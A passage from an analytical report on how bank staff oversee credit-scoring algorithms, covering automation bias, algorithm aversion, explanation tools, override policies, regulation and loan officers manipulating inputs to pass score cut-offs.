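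The effect on decisions is much less certain. Recruiters without AI were right 72% of the time, those with the 85% tool about 74% and those with the 75% tool about 75%. The difference between the two tools could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The evidence favoured the weaker tool only on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

Recruiters with the 85% accurate tool would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its recommendations. Some of them may have stopped paying attention, but as a group they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct recommendations than through inattention. Even recruiters whose tool was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations. More experienced recruiters gained more from the weak tool and less from the near-perfect one, probably because they were more willing to trust their own judgement.

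Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes get better joint human-AI decisions from a lower-quality AI. *AI and ethics* (2024), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), replies that this is not a credible option where accuracy is critical, as in financial reporting. The objection is sound, and even without it, the experiment's evidence on accuracy is too weak to justify buying a worse model. A bank can still use the finding about effort. When it upgrades a model, it should expect its reviewers to look less closely and should not assume that they will still catch the same share of errors.

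### Rare errors change what looks suspicious

A reviewer who reads every file can still miss a larger share of errors when errors become rarer. Suppose a mismatch between stated income and bank statements appears in 60% of the loans that will default and 5% of the sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 recommended approvals will default, the reviewer finds the mismatch in 120 bad loans and 40 sound ones, so three in four mismatches are in loans that will default. If only 10 of the 1,000 will default, she finds it in 6 bad loans and about 50 sound ones. Nearly nine in ten mismatches are then in sound loans, and she learns to approve loans despite them.

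That lesson is correct if she wants to be right as often as possible, but wrong for the hairdresser's bank, where a default costs ten times as much as a lost customer. Declining all 56 loans would avoid £36,000 in losses and give up about £30,000 in profit, and telephoning the applicants first would probably do better still. A bonus for accuracy would not solve the problem, because she is more accurate when she ignores the mismatch.

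Psychologists have mostly studied this pattern in visual searches. People searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons, for example, miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. The effect may be smaller in lending, since loan officers have minutes instead of seconds and can ask questions. But they also get less feedback and may wait a year to learn that they missed something, while a luggage screener can learn at once whether a bag held a weapon.

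### Workload

Accepting a recommendation is usually less work than rejecting it. An approval may take one click, while an override may require a written reason and a second signature. If a full check takes 12 minutes, a reviewer with seven hours can check 35 files. If 60 arrive, she might check 35 fully and accept the recommendations on the other 25 without checking them. If full checks catch 40% of errors, she would then catch about 23% of the errors across all 60 files.

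According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military to explain both complacency and automation bias as problems of how people allocate attention. People were especially likely to skip independent checks when they were under cognitive load. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

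Rising workload and falling effort can reinforce each other. When reviewers speed up because the algorithm has improved, a manager who tracks throughput may conclude that they have spare time and assign them more files. The reviewers then have to keep up the faster pace even when a file needs closer review.

### A discriminatory algorithm and its overseers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory algorithm. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, which stood in for a loan, they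 received money and chose how much to pay back. In the other, which stood in for a job, they did sums for five minutes. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned, and the recruiters' pay on how many sums one of their chosen workers had completed.

The professionals decided alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, contributed to an applicant's grade. Users therefore had enough information to spot the bias.

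Participants did not distinguish good advice from bad. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, and neither had much influence on their choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's account of the project, likewise reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

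The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Reviewers who mostly ignore an algorithm can still pass on its bias if they give its advice a little weight in every case, because a consistent tilt against one group does not cancel out the way random mistakes partly do.

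Whether this was over-reliance depends on the reviewers' goal. The experiment paid participants for performance, not fairness, and the generic models looked more accurate (92% versus 85% in the banking task), although the researchers had no separate test data to confirm this. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. They relied on the AI too little to maximise profit, but they also accepted advice that they should have corrected to ensure equal treatment. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that wants its reviewers to catch discrimination has to tell them so, because they may otherwise reasonably assume that their job is to predict repayment.

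### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

The usual remedy for over-reliance is to show reviewers why the algorithm made its recommendation, on the view that people over-rely because they can't see how the model works. For example, an officer who learns that a score rests mainly on the applicant's income can check whether the income is right.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 online participants, who were not bank staff, each judged ten loan applications. For each application, they first decided alone from 11 facts about the applicant, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their decision. The AI was right in 70% of cases. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chat with fixed options, a version of that chat that drew attention to the participant's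 own criteria, or an open-ended conversation with an assistant built on the large language model GPT-4.

| Explanation | Agreed with the AI | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chat with fixed options | 89% | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chat based on the user's criteria | 85% | 26% | 52% | 64% |
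| Language model assistant | 89% | 11% | 48% | 63% |

All the explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Participants switched to its right answers somewhat more often, though the increase was statistically significant only for the chat with fixed options. They also gave up their own right answers much more often. The gains and losses roughly offset each other, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Anchoring on a score seen first can't explain why participants abandoned right answers, since they had all committed to an answer already. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the AI.

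Two other experiments had similar results. ScienceBlog reports on a study led by Maria De-Arteaga of the University of Texas, in which participants could override an AI that guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Giving participants explanations did not lead to better or fairer decisions. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. However, the article also mentions child welfare experts in the UK who did correct wrong advice.

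An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached its result even when the result is wrong. If a model misreads a cleaner's income as £300,000, a faithful explanation will list high income as the main reason to approve the loan. This helps only reviewers who compare the figure with the payslip, while others will see it as a further reason to approve.

People's ability to catch an algorithm's mistakes also depends on the kind of error. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* tested whether consumers could spot mistakes in credit decisions caused by incorrect data or flawed logic. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA, listing the data that the AI had used made incorrect inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. Bank staff might spot incorrect data better than consumers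 because they know what a normal file looks like, but a bank would need to test that.

The microloan evaluators who benefited from explanations also had rich information about the applicant. Lu told ASU News that seeing the model's rationale did not make evaluators disagree with the model substantially more often, so it mainly helped them choose better cases for disagreement. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants had only the facts that the AI had already used, so they had little to test an explanation against. *Trusting the Tool* makes a similar distinction based on earlier research, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

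### Fluent text from generative assistants

Junior analysts who misunderstand a company's accounts often write about them unclearly, which gives the approver a familiar warning sign. A generative assistant removes that sign because it writes with the same confidence whether it has used the right figure or the wrong one. The draft also steers the approver's attention towards the claims it contains. An approver who reads a credit narrative about rising sales and a loyal customer base may check both claims and never notice that the draft leaves out a tax debt.

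The language model assistant tested by He and colleagues shows that a sense of understanding can be misleading. Its users spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for people who saw no explanation. Yet when they had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time. They were also significantly worse than users of the other explanation tools at identifying which facts had driven the AI's predictions. They did not report unusually high trust in the AI, so a bank that surveyed its staff about trust, or timed their reviews, could miss the problem. The assistant used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer model might give more accurate answers, but it would presumably be at least as fluent.

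Research from 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond this experiment. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which fluent assistance from language models gave people doing knowledge work a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites earlier studies that link over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. A long credit narrative for a complicated business involves both.

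Checks that do not depend on how well the text reads are therefore more useful than a general instruction to be sceptical. Shaun Taylor, chief financial officer for the Americas at Standard Chartered, told ICAEW that he could not see AI replacing basic controls such as reconciliations and matching transactions to invoices. An approver who compares each figure in a draft with the source document will find a wrong one even if the draft is well written. Comparing figures will not reveal what the draft has left out, so someone still has to read the source documents in at least some cases.

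### Two reviewers who accept 99%

Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 recommendations from a model that is wrong in 1% of cases, and each accepts 990. Anna reads every file, corrects eight of the ten errors and mistakenly overturns two correct recommendations. Ben reads none of the files and overrides ten recommendations at random because his manager questions anyone who never overrides. On average, he corrects 0.1 errors and overturns 9.9 correct recommendations. Anna's final decisions include 4 errors and Ben's about 20, twice as many as the model would have made alone.

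Their acceptance rates are identical because the rate counts overrides without distinguishing the good ones from the bad. If r is the share of recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and d is the share of the model's errors that she corrects, then

final error rate = e + r − 2ed.

For both reviewers, e and r are 1%, so the final error rate is 2% − 2% × d. It ranges from zero for a reviewer who catches every error to 2% for one who catches none. The acceptance rate does not measure d, which determines where in this range a reviewer falls.

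Researchers have had the same trouble. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that acceptance measures can't separate people who rely on the AI from people whose own judgement happens to agree with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that users who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying with it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists several tests for excessive reliance, but the simpler ones don't flag Ben. One flags reviewers whose acceptance rate exceeds the model's accuracy, but for Ben both are 99%. Another flags reviewers who accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones, but Ben accepts 99% of each. A stricter test compares two groups of accepted recommendations: wrong ones where the reviewer would have been right alone, and right ones where the reviewer would have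 been wrong alone. The bank can't apply this test to Ben because he has never formed his own view, so it doesn't know what he would have decided without the model.

Rechecking a sample of files may not help much. If the bank rechecks 50 files per reviewer, each reviewer's sample has a 61% chance of containing no wrong recommendations, and Anna and Ben look almost the same when the recommendations are right. Seeded cases avoid this problem because the bank supplies the errors itself.

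While the model is this good, Ben arguably does little harm, but the bank would do better to accept every recommendation automatically. It would save his salary, and its records would no longer show a human check that never happens. The greater danger comes when the model deteriorates. Suppose a fault in a data feed raises its error rate from 1% to 8%. If Anna works as she did before, her acceptance rate drops to about 93%, which should alert the bank, and about 18 of her next 1,000 decisions are wrong. Ben still accepts 99%, and about 88 of his next 1,000 decisions are wrong.

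## Overrides: when staff depart from the recommendation

Low-side overrides (approvals below the cut-off) and high-side overrides (refusals above it) reverse the recommended decision. Other overrides change only the terms of the loan. An officer who follows a recommendation to lend can still offer £8,000 instead of £10,000, charge a different interest rate or allow five years for repayment instead of three. When the borrower is a business, the algorithm grades it on a scale of, say, 1 to 15, and managers often move it up or down by one or more grades before anyone decides on a loan. Bankers call this notching.

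An override that turns an approval into a refusal is either right or wrong, but a change to a loan's terms can be better or worse by any amount. An officer who improves the terms of six loans by £50 each and worsens four by £200 each is right most of the time but still costs the bank £500. The bank therefore has to measure how much each change of terms gains or loses, as well as count how many were right.

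An override rate depends on which group is used as the denominator. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance the agency has since withdrawn, recommended calculating separate rates for applicants above and below the cut-off. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off. If staff decline 35 of them and approve 30 of the other 300, the high-side rate is 35/700, or 5%, and the low-side rate is 30/300, or 10%. A bank that divided the 30 by all 695 approved loans would report a low-side rate of 4.3%.

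Some banks also left the cases that staff handle most out of their override counts. If applications scoring between 190 and 210 went to an analyst, these banks counted only approvals below 190 and refusals above 210 as overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended treating 210 as the cut-off, so that an approval inside the band, such as the hairdresser's loan, would count as a low-side override.

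### Under-reliance and algorithm aversion

Chen and colleagues, citing Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors (2015), define algorithm aversion as avoiding an algorithm's help, or relying on it less, even when this makes one's own performance worse. Under-reliance can also have other causes. A reviewer who overrides a correct recommendation may have misread a real piece of information or wanted to please a customer, neither of which involves distrust of the algorithm.

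In those experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the algorithm's. Loan officers have many occasions to react the same way. They hear about defaults on loans the algorithm recommended, but not about the defaults it prevented, because the bank turned those applicants away.

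Managers may also ignore what an algorithm adds. In a study by Carter and Hersh at a large bank, cited in *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022), most managers did not change their beliefs after seeing an algorithm's insights into loan performance. That result alone can't show whether the managers were averse to the algorithm or had good reasons to disagree with it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. A bank might therefore gain acceptance for its recommended credit limits by letting officers change each one by up to 10%, which also restricts the damage from a bad adjustment. This is harder to arrange when the only options are to approve or refuse a loan. People who are more willing to use an algorithm do not necessarily make better decisions with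 it, because their adjustments may make its recommendations worse.

### A slider for 428 lenders

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested adjustments in a randomised experiment with 428 lenders. The lenders were suppliers, not banks. Suppliers do a great deal of lending by letting customers pay later, as when a timber merchant lets a builder pay next month. All the lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether a business will pay on time, scores it from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line.

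On 30 November 2018, a random half of the suppliers received a slider that started at the recommended credit line for each customer. They could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive", and the platform told them to do so if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. The other half saw only the recommendation.

Suppliers already used discretion before the experiment, when the amounts they lent differed from the recommendations by 62% on average. The slider made this easier because many suppliers needed the platform's credit report to get a loan approved internally, and moving the slider changed the figure on the report. After the slider's introduction, departures from the recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers who had it than among the rest. The platform did not save the slider's positions, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent.

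Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They cut many credit lines slightly, raised a smaller number by a lot, and moved some lending to customers with lower scores. Even so, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time over the next two months fell by 13% more than in the other group. The probability that a debt would go to a collection agency also fell further.

These gains came only from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model probably had little information. For public companies, and for private companies with accounts, the slider made no measurable difference to payment. Where customers had an above-average number of suppliers to borrow from, the adjustments made payment worse. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers were accepting more risk to win business, and they report that orders rose 68% more in the slider group.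 That figure is surprisingly large and comes partly from customers' own projections, so it is weak evidence of how much business the extra risk brought in. But the explanation is plausible, and a bank that judged such overrides by late payments alone would miss what the lender was trying to achieve.

The platform assigned the slider at random, so the suppliers who had it should have started out no more skilled or cautious than the others. That makes the average result more convincing than a comparison of lenders who had chosen different policies. But the follow-up lasted only two months, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, which matters most for the results on particular groups of customers. One of the researchers sits on the platform's advisory board. Suppliers visit their customers and see their orders, so they may know more than a typical loan officer does,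 and a bank should not expect the same improvement from giving its officers a slider.

### Loan officers who changed the algorithm's terms

The Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied has made lending decisions in three ways. Officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an algorithm decided alone from 2021 until mid-2023. Since then, the algorithm has recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and officers have made the final decision. The lender brought its officers back partly to reach clients for whom soft information might matter more, and partly in response to a government cap on interest rates.

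The officers made large changes to the algorithm's terms. In 2024 they approved an average of 161,846 yuan where the algorithm recommended 126,947. They charged 14.5% a year instead of 18.2% and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17. Across 18,490 loans, the officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan a loan, while the researchers estimate that the algorithm's terms would have earned 12,109. The officers' terms were better for 57% of the loans.

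The officers' average profit was 1,044 yuan (about 9%) higher than the algorithm's, but they also approved about 27% more money per loan. Their average profit was 8.1% of the average amount approved, compared with 9.5% for the algorithm. The officers therefore seem to have earned more by lending more, while earning less on each yuan. The lender still gains from this if it had no better use for the extra money.

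The algorithm's 12,109 yuan is an estimate because nobody can observe how the same loan would have turned out on other terms. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers with a lower limit would have drawn proportionately less, and that different terms would not have changed their likelihood of default. The second assumption is doubtful, since a smaller loan is easier to repay and a higher interest rate makes repayment harder. Where the algorithm recommended declining the applicant, they assume the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

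The data also cover only loans that officers approved. If an officer turned away a good borrower whom the algorithm had recommended, the data do not include the lost profit. The 57% is therefore a success rate for loans that officers made, and the rate for all their overrides could be higher or lower.

The researchers then looked at when the officers' terms added more or less profit. The table gives the difference associated with each circumstance, in yuan per 100,000 yuan approved.

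| Circumstance | Difference in the officers' gain |
|---|---|
| Officer's comments mention support from the borrower's family | +460 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or an oddity in cash flow | +440 |
| Comments are among the longest quarter | +366 |
| An existing client or an acquaintance of an officer referred the borrower | +219 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same town | −998 |
| Officer lags behind colleagues in approvals | −700 |
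| Decision falls close to a national holiday | −385 |
| Decision falls in the busiest hours of the day | −233 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | −1,465 |
| Officer asks for data that the algorithm has already processed | −481 |

The first four rows list signs of soft information, such as a son's offer to help pay the interest. The officers' gain fell sharply when they shared a hometown with the borrower, presumably because the tie brought favouritism as well as any soft information. The pressure to approve loans came from colleagues as well as targets, because the lender displayed each officer's progress in real time on a large screen. The lower gains in busy hours and around holidays are consistent with fatigue.

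The evidence on algorithm aversion, in the last two rows, is the least convincing. An officer who does badly with a borrower who has several debts may not distrust the algorithm; it may just be better at such cases. The effect of asking for data again was too small to distinguish from chance when the researchers considered all the circumstances together. None of these circumstances would help much in predicting whether a particular override will pay. Each explains only about 1% to 2% of the variation between loans, even combined with the officer, the month and the borrower's industry.

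Staff did worse with borrowers who had several lenders, both here and in the slider experiment. Costello and colleagues attribute this to competition, and Chen and colleagues to algorithm aversion. A simpler explanation that fits both results is that borrowers with several lenders have more payment data, so the model has more information and staff have less to add.

### Adjustments that a model can predict

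Neither study could observe the private information that supposedly made the adjustments useful. Costello and colleagues point out that suppliers adjusted the same customer's credit by very different amounts in the same month. This suggests that the suppliers were not all reacting to the same public news, but random error would produce the same spread.

Harding and Vasconcelos examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US bank between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard produced a preliminary rating from 1 (safest) to 15, and a manager then set the final one. Managers often changed the rating, mostly towards higher risk, and in some cases moved a customer from 7 to 13. They may have leaned towards caution because their performance reviews depended on how much risk the bank took, while separate loan officers had the job of finding business.

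The researchers trained machine learning models on the information in the bank's databases, including recorded judgements about matters such as the quality of a borrower's management. The models reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Financial variables contributed most to the predictions, although the scorecard already used many of them. Some of the remaining differences depended on which manager did the rating, so two managers could grade the same company differently.

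If a model can predict a manager's adjustment from the bank's records, the manager is mostly not adding private information. The bank could add the missing variables to the scorecard and get the same adjustment more cheaply and consistently. Someone would still have to meet the borrower and record that the management is weak before a model could use that fact. Managers may therefore be more useful for collecting data than for making the final decision.

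Predictable adjustments can still improve ratings. For example, managers who always downgrade restaurants with heavy debts may be correcting a real flaw in the scorecard. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the notches improved the ratings, because the data contained only 359 defaults. Even with the models' 95% accuracy, managers may have used private information in the few ratings that the models got wrong, which could include the cases where that information mattered most.

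### Judging overrides by their outcomes

Low-side overrides become loans, so the bank eventually learns whether the borrowers repaid. These loans usually default more often than ordinary loans because the borrowers had lower scores. It is fairer to compare their default rate with the rate the model predicted for the same borrowers.

Suppose staff make 100 low-side overrides to applicants with a predicted default probability of 12% each. The model predicts 12 defaults and only 7 occur. If the model is right and the officers know nothing extra, the number of defaults will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

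√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(100 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 3.2.

The gap of five defaults is about 1.5 standard deviations. An officer who picked applicants at random would see seven or fewer defaults about 8% of the time, so in a bank with 20 such officers, one or two would probably look this good by luck. With 1,000 overrides, 120 predicted defaults and 70 actual ones, the standard deviation is 10.3 and the gap is about 4.9 standard deviations. The default rate is 7% in both examples, but chance is no longer a reasonable explanation in the second.

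Before crediting the officers with skill, the bank should check the model against loans that nobody overrode. If the economy improved and loans just above the cut-off also defaulted 40% less often than predicted, the expected number of defaults would fall from 120 to about 72, and the officers' 70 would be no evidence of skill. Borrowers also tend to default together in a recession, so results vary more than the formula allows and the bank needs data from several years.

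Officers who override the recommendation can beat the predicted default rate and still lose the bank money. At the hairdresser's bank, where a loan earns £600 or loses £6,000, the break-even default rate is about 9%. If 10 of the 100 borrowers default, the officers have done better than the predicted 12, but the bank has lost £6,000. With 7 defaults it makes £13,800. The bank needs to know both whether its officers can pick the safer borrowers from a risky group and whether those borrowers default rarely enough for the loans to be profitable.

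Overrides can also distort the model. If officers approve only the soundest low-scoring applicants, the bank's records will show low-scoring borrowers repaying rather well. A new model trained on those records would underestimate the risk of other low-scoring applicants. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's credit card examination manual, warns that overrides can seriously compromise a model's results and later validation. Marking each override in the data lets the bank's modellers allow for this.

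High-side overrides are much harder to judge because a declined applicant leaves no repayment record. Officers who decline too many applicants look careful, since the loans they refuse cannot default. The bank can check credit bureau files, which may show whether the applicant later borrowed elsewhere and repaid. That evidence is incomplete because some applicants find no other lender and others borrow on different terms.

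A more reliable method is to lend to some of the refused applicants. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes large lenders that briefly approved every applicant, with low credit limits for those they would normally have declined. A bank could similarly make small loans to a random sample of its high-side overrides. If it lent £500 to each of 200 such applicants and 15% defaulted, it would lose about £3,900, assuming that profits and losses shrink in proportion to the loan. This is a modest price for learning whether the refusals were justified. The test is imperfect, because people may repay £500 more easily than £10,000. The sample has to be random because officers would otherwise pick the applicants they doubted least.

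If the bank assigns files at random, it can also compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose two teams each receive 10,000 applications above the cut-off. The lenient team declines 500 and has 400 defaults, and the strict team declines 1,500 and has 320. If the lenient team would have approved everyone the strict team did, its extra 1,000 loans produced 80 extra defaults. That default rate of 8% is just below break-even, so the strict team's extra refusals cost the bank money. But chance could easily move the 80 extra defaults by about 25 in either direction, so even a large lender would need to repeat the comparison.

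### A working override process

An override process should let officers use what they know and record enough to check later whether they were right. It starts with a written list of permitted grounds. The OCC distinguished three types of override. A policy override follows a special rule, such as one for existing customers. An informational override rests on facts that the model lacks, such as additional collateral, and an intuitive override rests on a gut feeling. The evidence from lending supports informational overrides most clearly. A bank can build stable policy rules into the recommendation system so that staff need not apply them by hand, and it can ask officers with a gut feeling to find the fact behind it before they override the recommendation.

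Each override then needs a reason code from a short list and a note of the evidence. Codes such as "income missing from the data" or "error in the credit file" are better than "good customer" because a colleague can check them. If the list has 40 codes, few will be used often enough to show whether they work. The officer handling the hairdresser's case might enter the following record.

| Field | Entry |
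|---|---|
| Recommendation | Decline, default probability 11% |
| Final decision | Approve £10,000 on standard terms |
| Officer's own estimate | Default probability 7% |
| Reason code | Income missing from the data |
| Evidence | Signed agreement with the stylist who will rent a chair |
| Second approver | Credit manager with no sales target |
| Outcome check | After 12 and 24 months |

An officer who overrides the model can record her own estimate of the default risk in a few seconds. With that estimate, the bank can later check whether the loans she rated at 7% defaulted about 7% of the time, as well as whether they defaulted less often than the model predicted.

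Banks usually limit how many overrides staff may make. According to a BankersOnline question-and-answer column, lenders had heard that OCC examiners looked more closely at banks that overrode more than 10% of scores, although the figure was not in any written procedure. The FDIC manual compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score. It also says that overrides may rise temporarily for good business reasons, such as staff still learning to trust a new system.

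A limit on the override rate works better as a trigger for an investigation than as a cap. If overrides jump from 5% to 12%, the model may be failing, and a cap would force officers to accept recommendations they can see are wrong. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* treats frequent overrides as a sign that the scoring system does not match the lender's policies or objectives. If so, the bank should change the model or the cut-off instead of asking staff to correct the same fault repeatedly. Limits on the size of each override make more sense as hard limits. For example, an officer might be allowed to change a credit line by up to 10% but need a colleague's approval for a larger change.

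The second approver should see the evidence and gain nothing from the loan. The hairdresser's bank can reasonably require a second signature for every low-side override and review only a sample of high-side ones, because a default costs it ten times as much as a lost customer. If it never reviews high-side overrides, however, officers can avoid questions by declining applicants. The approver should also check whether anyone edited the application data before the algorithm scored it, because staff can change an input to get the result they want without an override appearing in the log.

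Outcome tracking groups these records by reason code and by officer. The OCC advised banks to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective. This advice is sensible for a reason code with a thousand poor results, but a bank that applied it to an officer with only 100 overrides would often penalize the officer for bad luck.

Fairness checks compare applicants with similar scores. Suppose 400 men and 400 women score just below the cut-off, and staff approve 48 of the men (12%) and 24 of the women (6%). Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, but the gap does not prove discrimination, so someone has to read the files to see whether the approved men had stronger evidence than the women staff refused. The OCC told its examiners to make such comparisons for both approvals below the cut-off and refusals above it. Changes to terms and second reviews of refused applications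 need the same check, since the San Francisco Fed warns that inconsistent counteroffers and loosely defined second reviews can also lead to unlawful discrimination.

A reason for overriding the recommendation may be profitable but unfair. The Chinese officers added some of the most value with referred borrowers, but only people who already know a client or an officer can get a referral. If the bank's existing clients come mostly from one ethnic group, an override code for referrals will favour that group even if every officer applies it honestly.

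### Basel, EU and US rules

The most detailed rules on overrides concern internal ratings, which some banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. A safer rating generally means less capital, so an unjustified upgrade lets the bank hold less than its risks warrant. The Basel framework, the international standard that BIS (2022) publishes, requires these banks to monitor cases in which staff override a model's rating, exclude a variable or alter an input. The banks must name the people responsible for approving overrides and track the performance of overridden ratings separately. They also need written guidance on combining the model's result with human judgement, and that judgement must consider relevant information the model leaves out.

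For loans to companies, governments and other banks, the BIS text requires that someone who does not stand to benefit directly from the loan make or approve the rating. It also requires a history of each borrower's ratings that shows which person or model was responsible. These requirements cover much of the process described above, but set no numerical limit on overrides and do not address fairness between applicants.

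Under Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks must document when staff may override a rating and who approves overrides. They must also analyse how overridden loans perform, including separately for each person who made overrides. Few people will make enough overrides in a year to support a firm conclusion, so banks may have to pool several years of data.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers overrides in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017), where PD is the probability of default and LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default. The section reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) recognises three ways for judgement to enter a rating. Staff can score a qualitative factor that the model uses, override an input or override the result.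 A bank that logged only overridden results would miss the other two.

Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a reference page on these rules, describes a test that any lender could use. The bank measures how well the ratings predict default before and after overrides. If overrides make the predictions significantly worse, it has to correct the way staff use them, and if there are many overrides, it has to improve the model. The EBA added, in answer to a bank's question, that default estimates must take overrides into account. If managers move the weakest companies from grade 5 to grade 6, the companies left in grade 5 will default less often than the group the model originally put there, so the bank has to estimate the risk of each grade after the moves.

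The 1997 US guidance covered ordinary credit scoring, where the Basel rules on internal ratings do not always apply. It told banks to set maximum override rates, report overrides by reason and state who may override a score and when. The OCC rescinded the guidance, including its appendix on overrides and fair lending, in its April 2026 bulletin on model risk, which does not mention overrides. National banks may keep using the old definitions and reports, but the OCC no longer publishes them as its examiners' expectations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, still applies, so a bank that approves one applicant below the cut-off and declines another with the same score needs to be able to explain why.

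## Incentives and altered inputs

Staff can change an algorithm's recommendation by editing an application's data before the algorithm scores it or by switching to another model. They then accept the recommendation, so neither action appears in the override log.

Suppose the hairdresser owes £14,000 on other loans, and an officer who wants to approve her enters £4,000. The model's estimate falls from 11% to 8%, the recommendation becomes an approval, and the officer accepts it. If the officer had entered the correct debt and approved the loan because of the second stylist's rent, that would have been an open override. If the hairdresser owed £4,000 and someone had typed £14,000 by mistake, changing the figure would have been an honest correction. A false figure does further damage because it stays in the records. If the hairdresser defaults, the data for the next model will include a default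 by a borrower who seemed to have little debt.

### Rescoring an application until it passes

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made between May 2008 and June 2010 at a large European bank, evidently a German one because it used Schufa credit scores. Loan officers there could not override the algorithm, which rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected any rated worse than the cut-off. The officer could then change the data and request a new rating. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. One risk management system kept every attempt, but officers were generally unaware of this and risk managers had rarely used that system.

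On the afternoon of 4 May 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one grade too low. Raising the income to €1,950 made no difference, but entering debts of €10,000 produced an 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, got another 12, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan, having made the last four attempts in less than two minutes.

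Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Managers also ranked them at least once a week on lists similar to the progress screen at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what an officer gained from improving a rating by one grade, so officers gained far more from getting an application past the cut-off than from improving the rating of one that had already passed.

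In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 and left the officers' sales targets unchanged. This let Berg and colleagues test whether the extra attempts moved with the cut-off.

| First rating | Average attempts with cut-off at 14 | Average attempts with cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
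| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Applications first rated 12 needed no special treatment in 2008, but once that rating meant rejection, officers scored such applications an average of 0.83 additional times.

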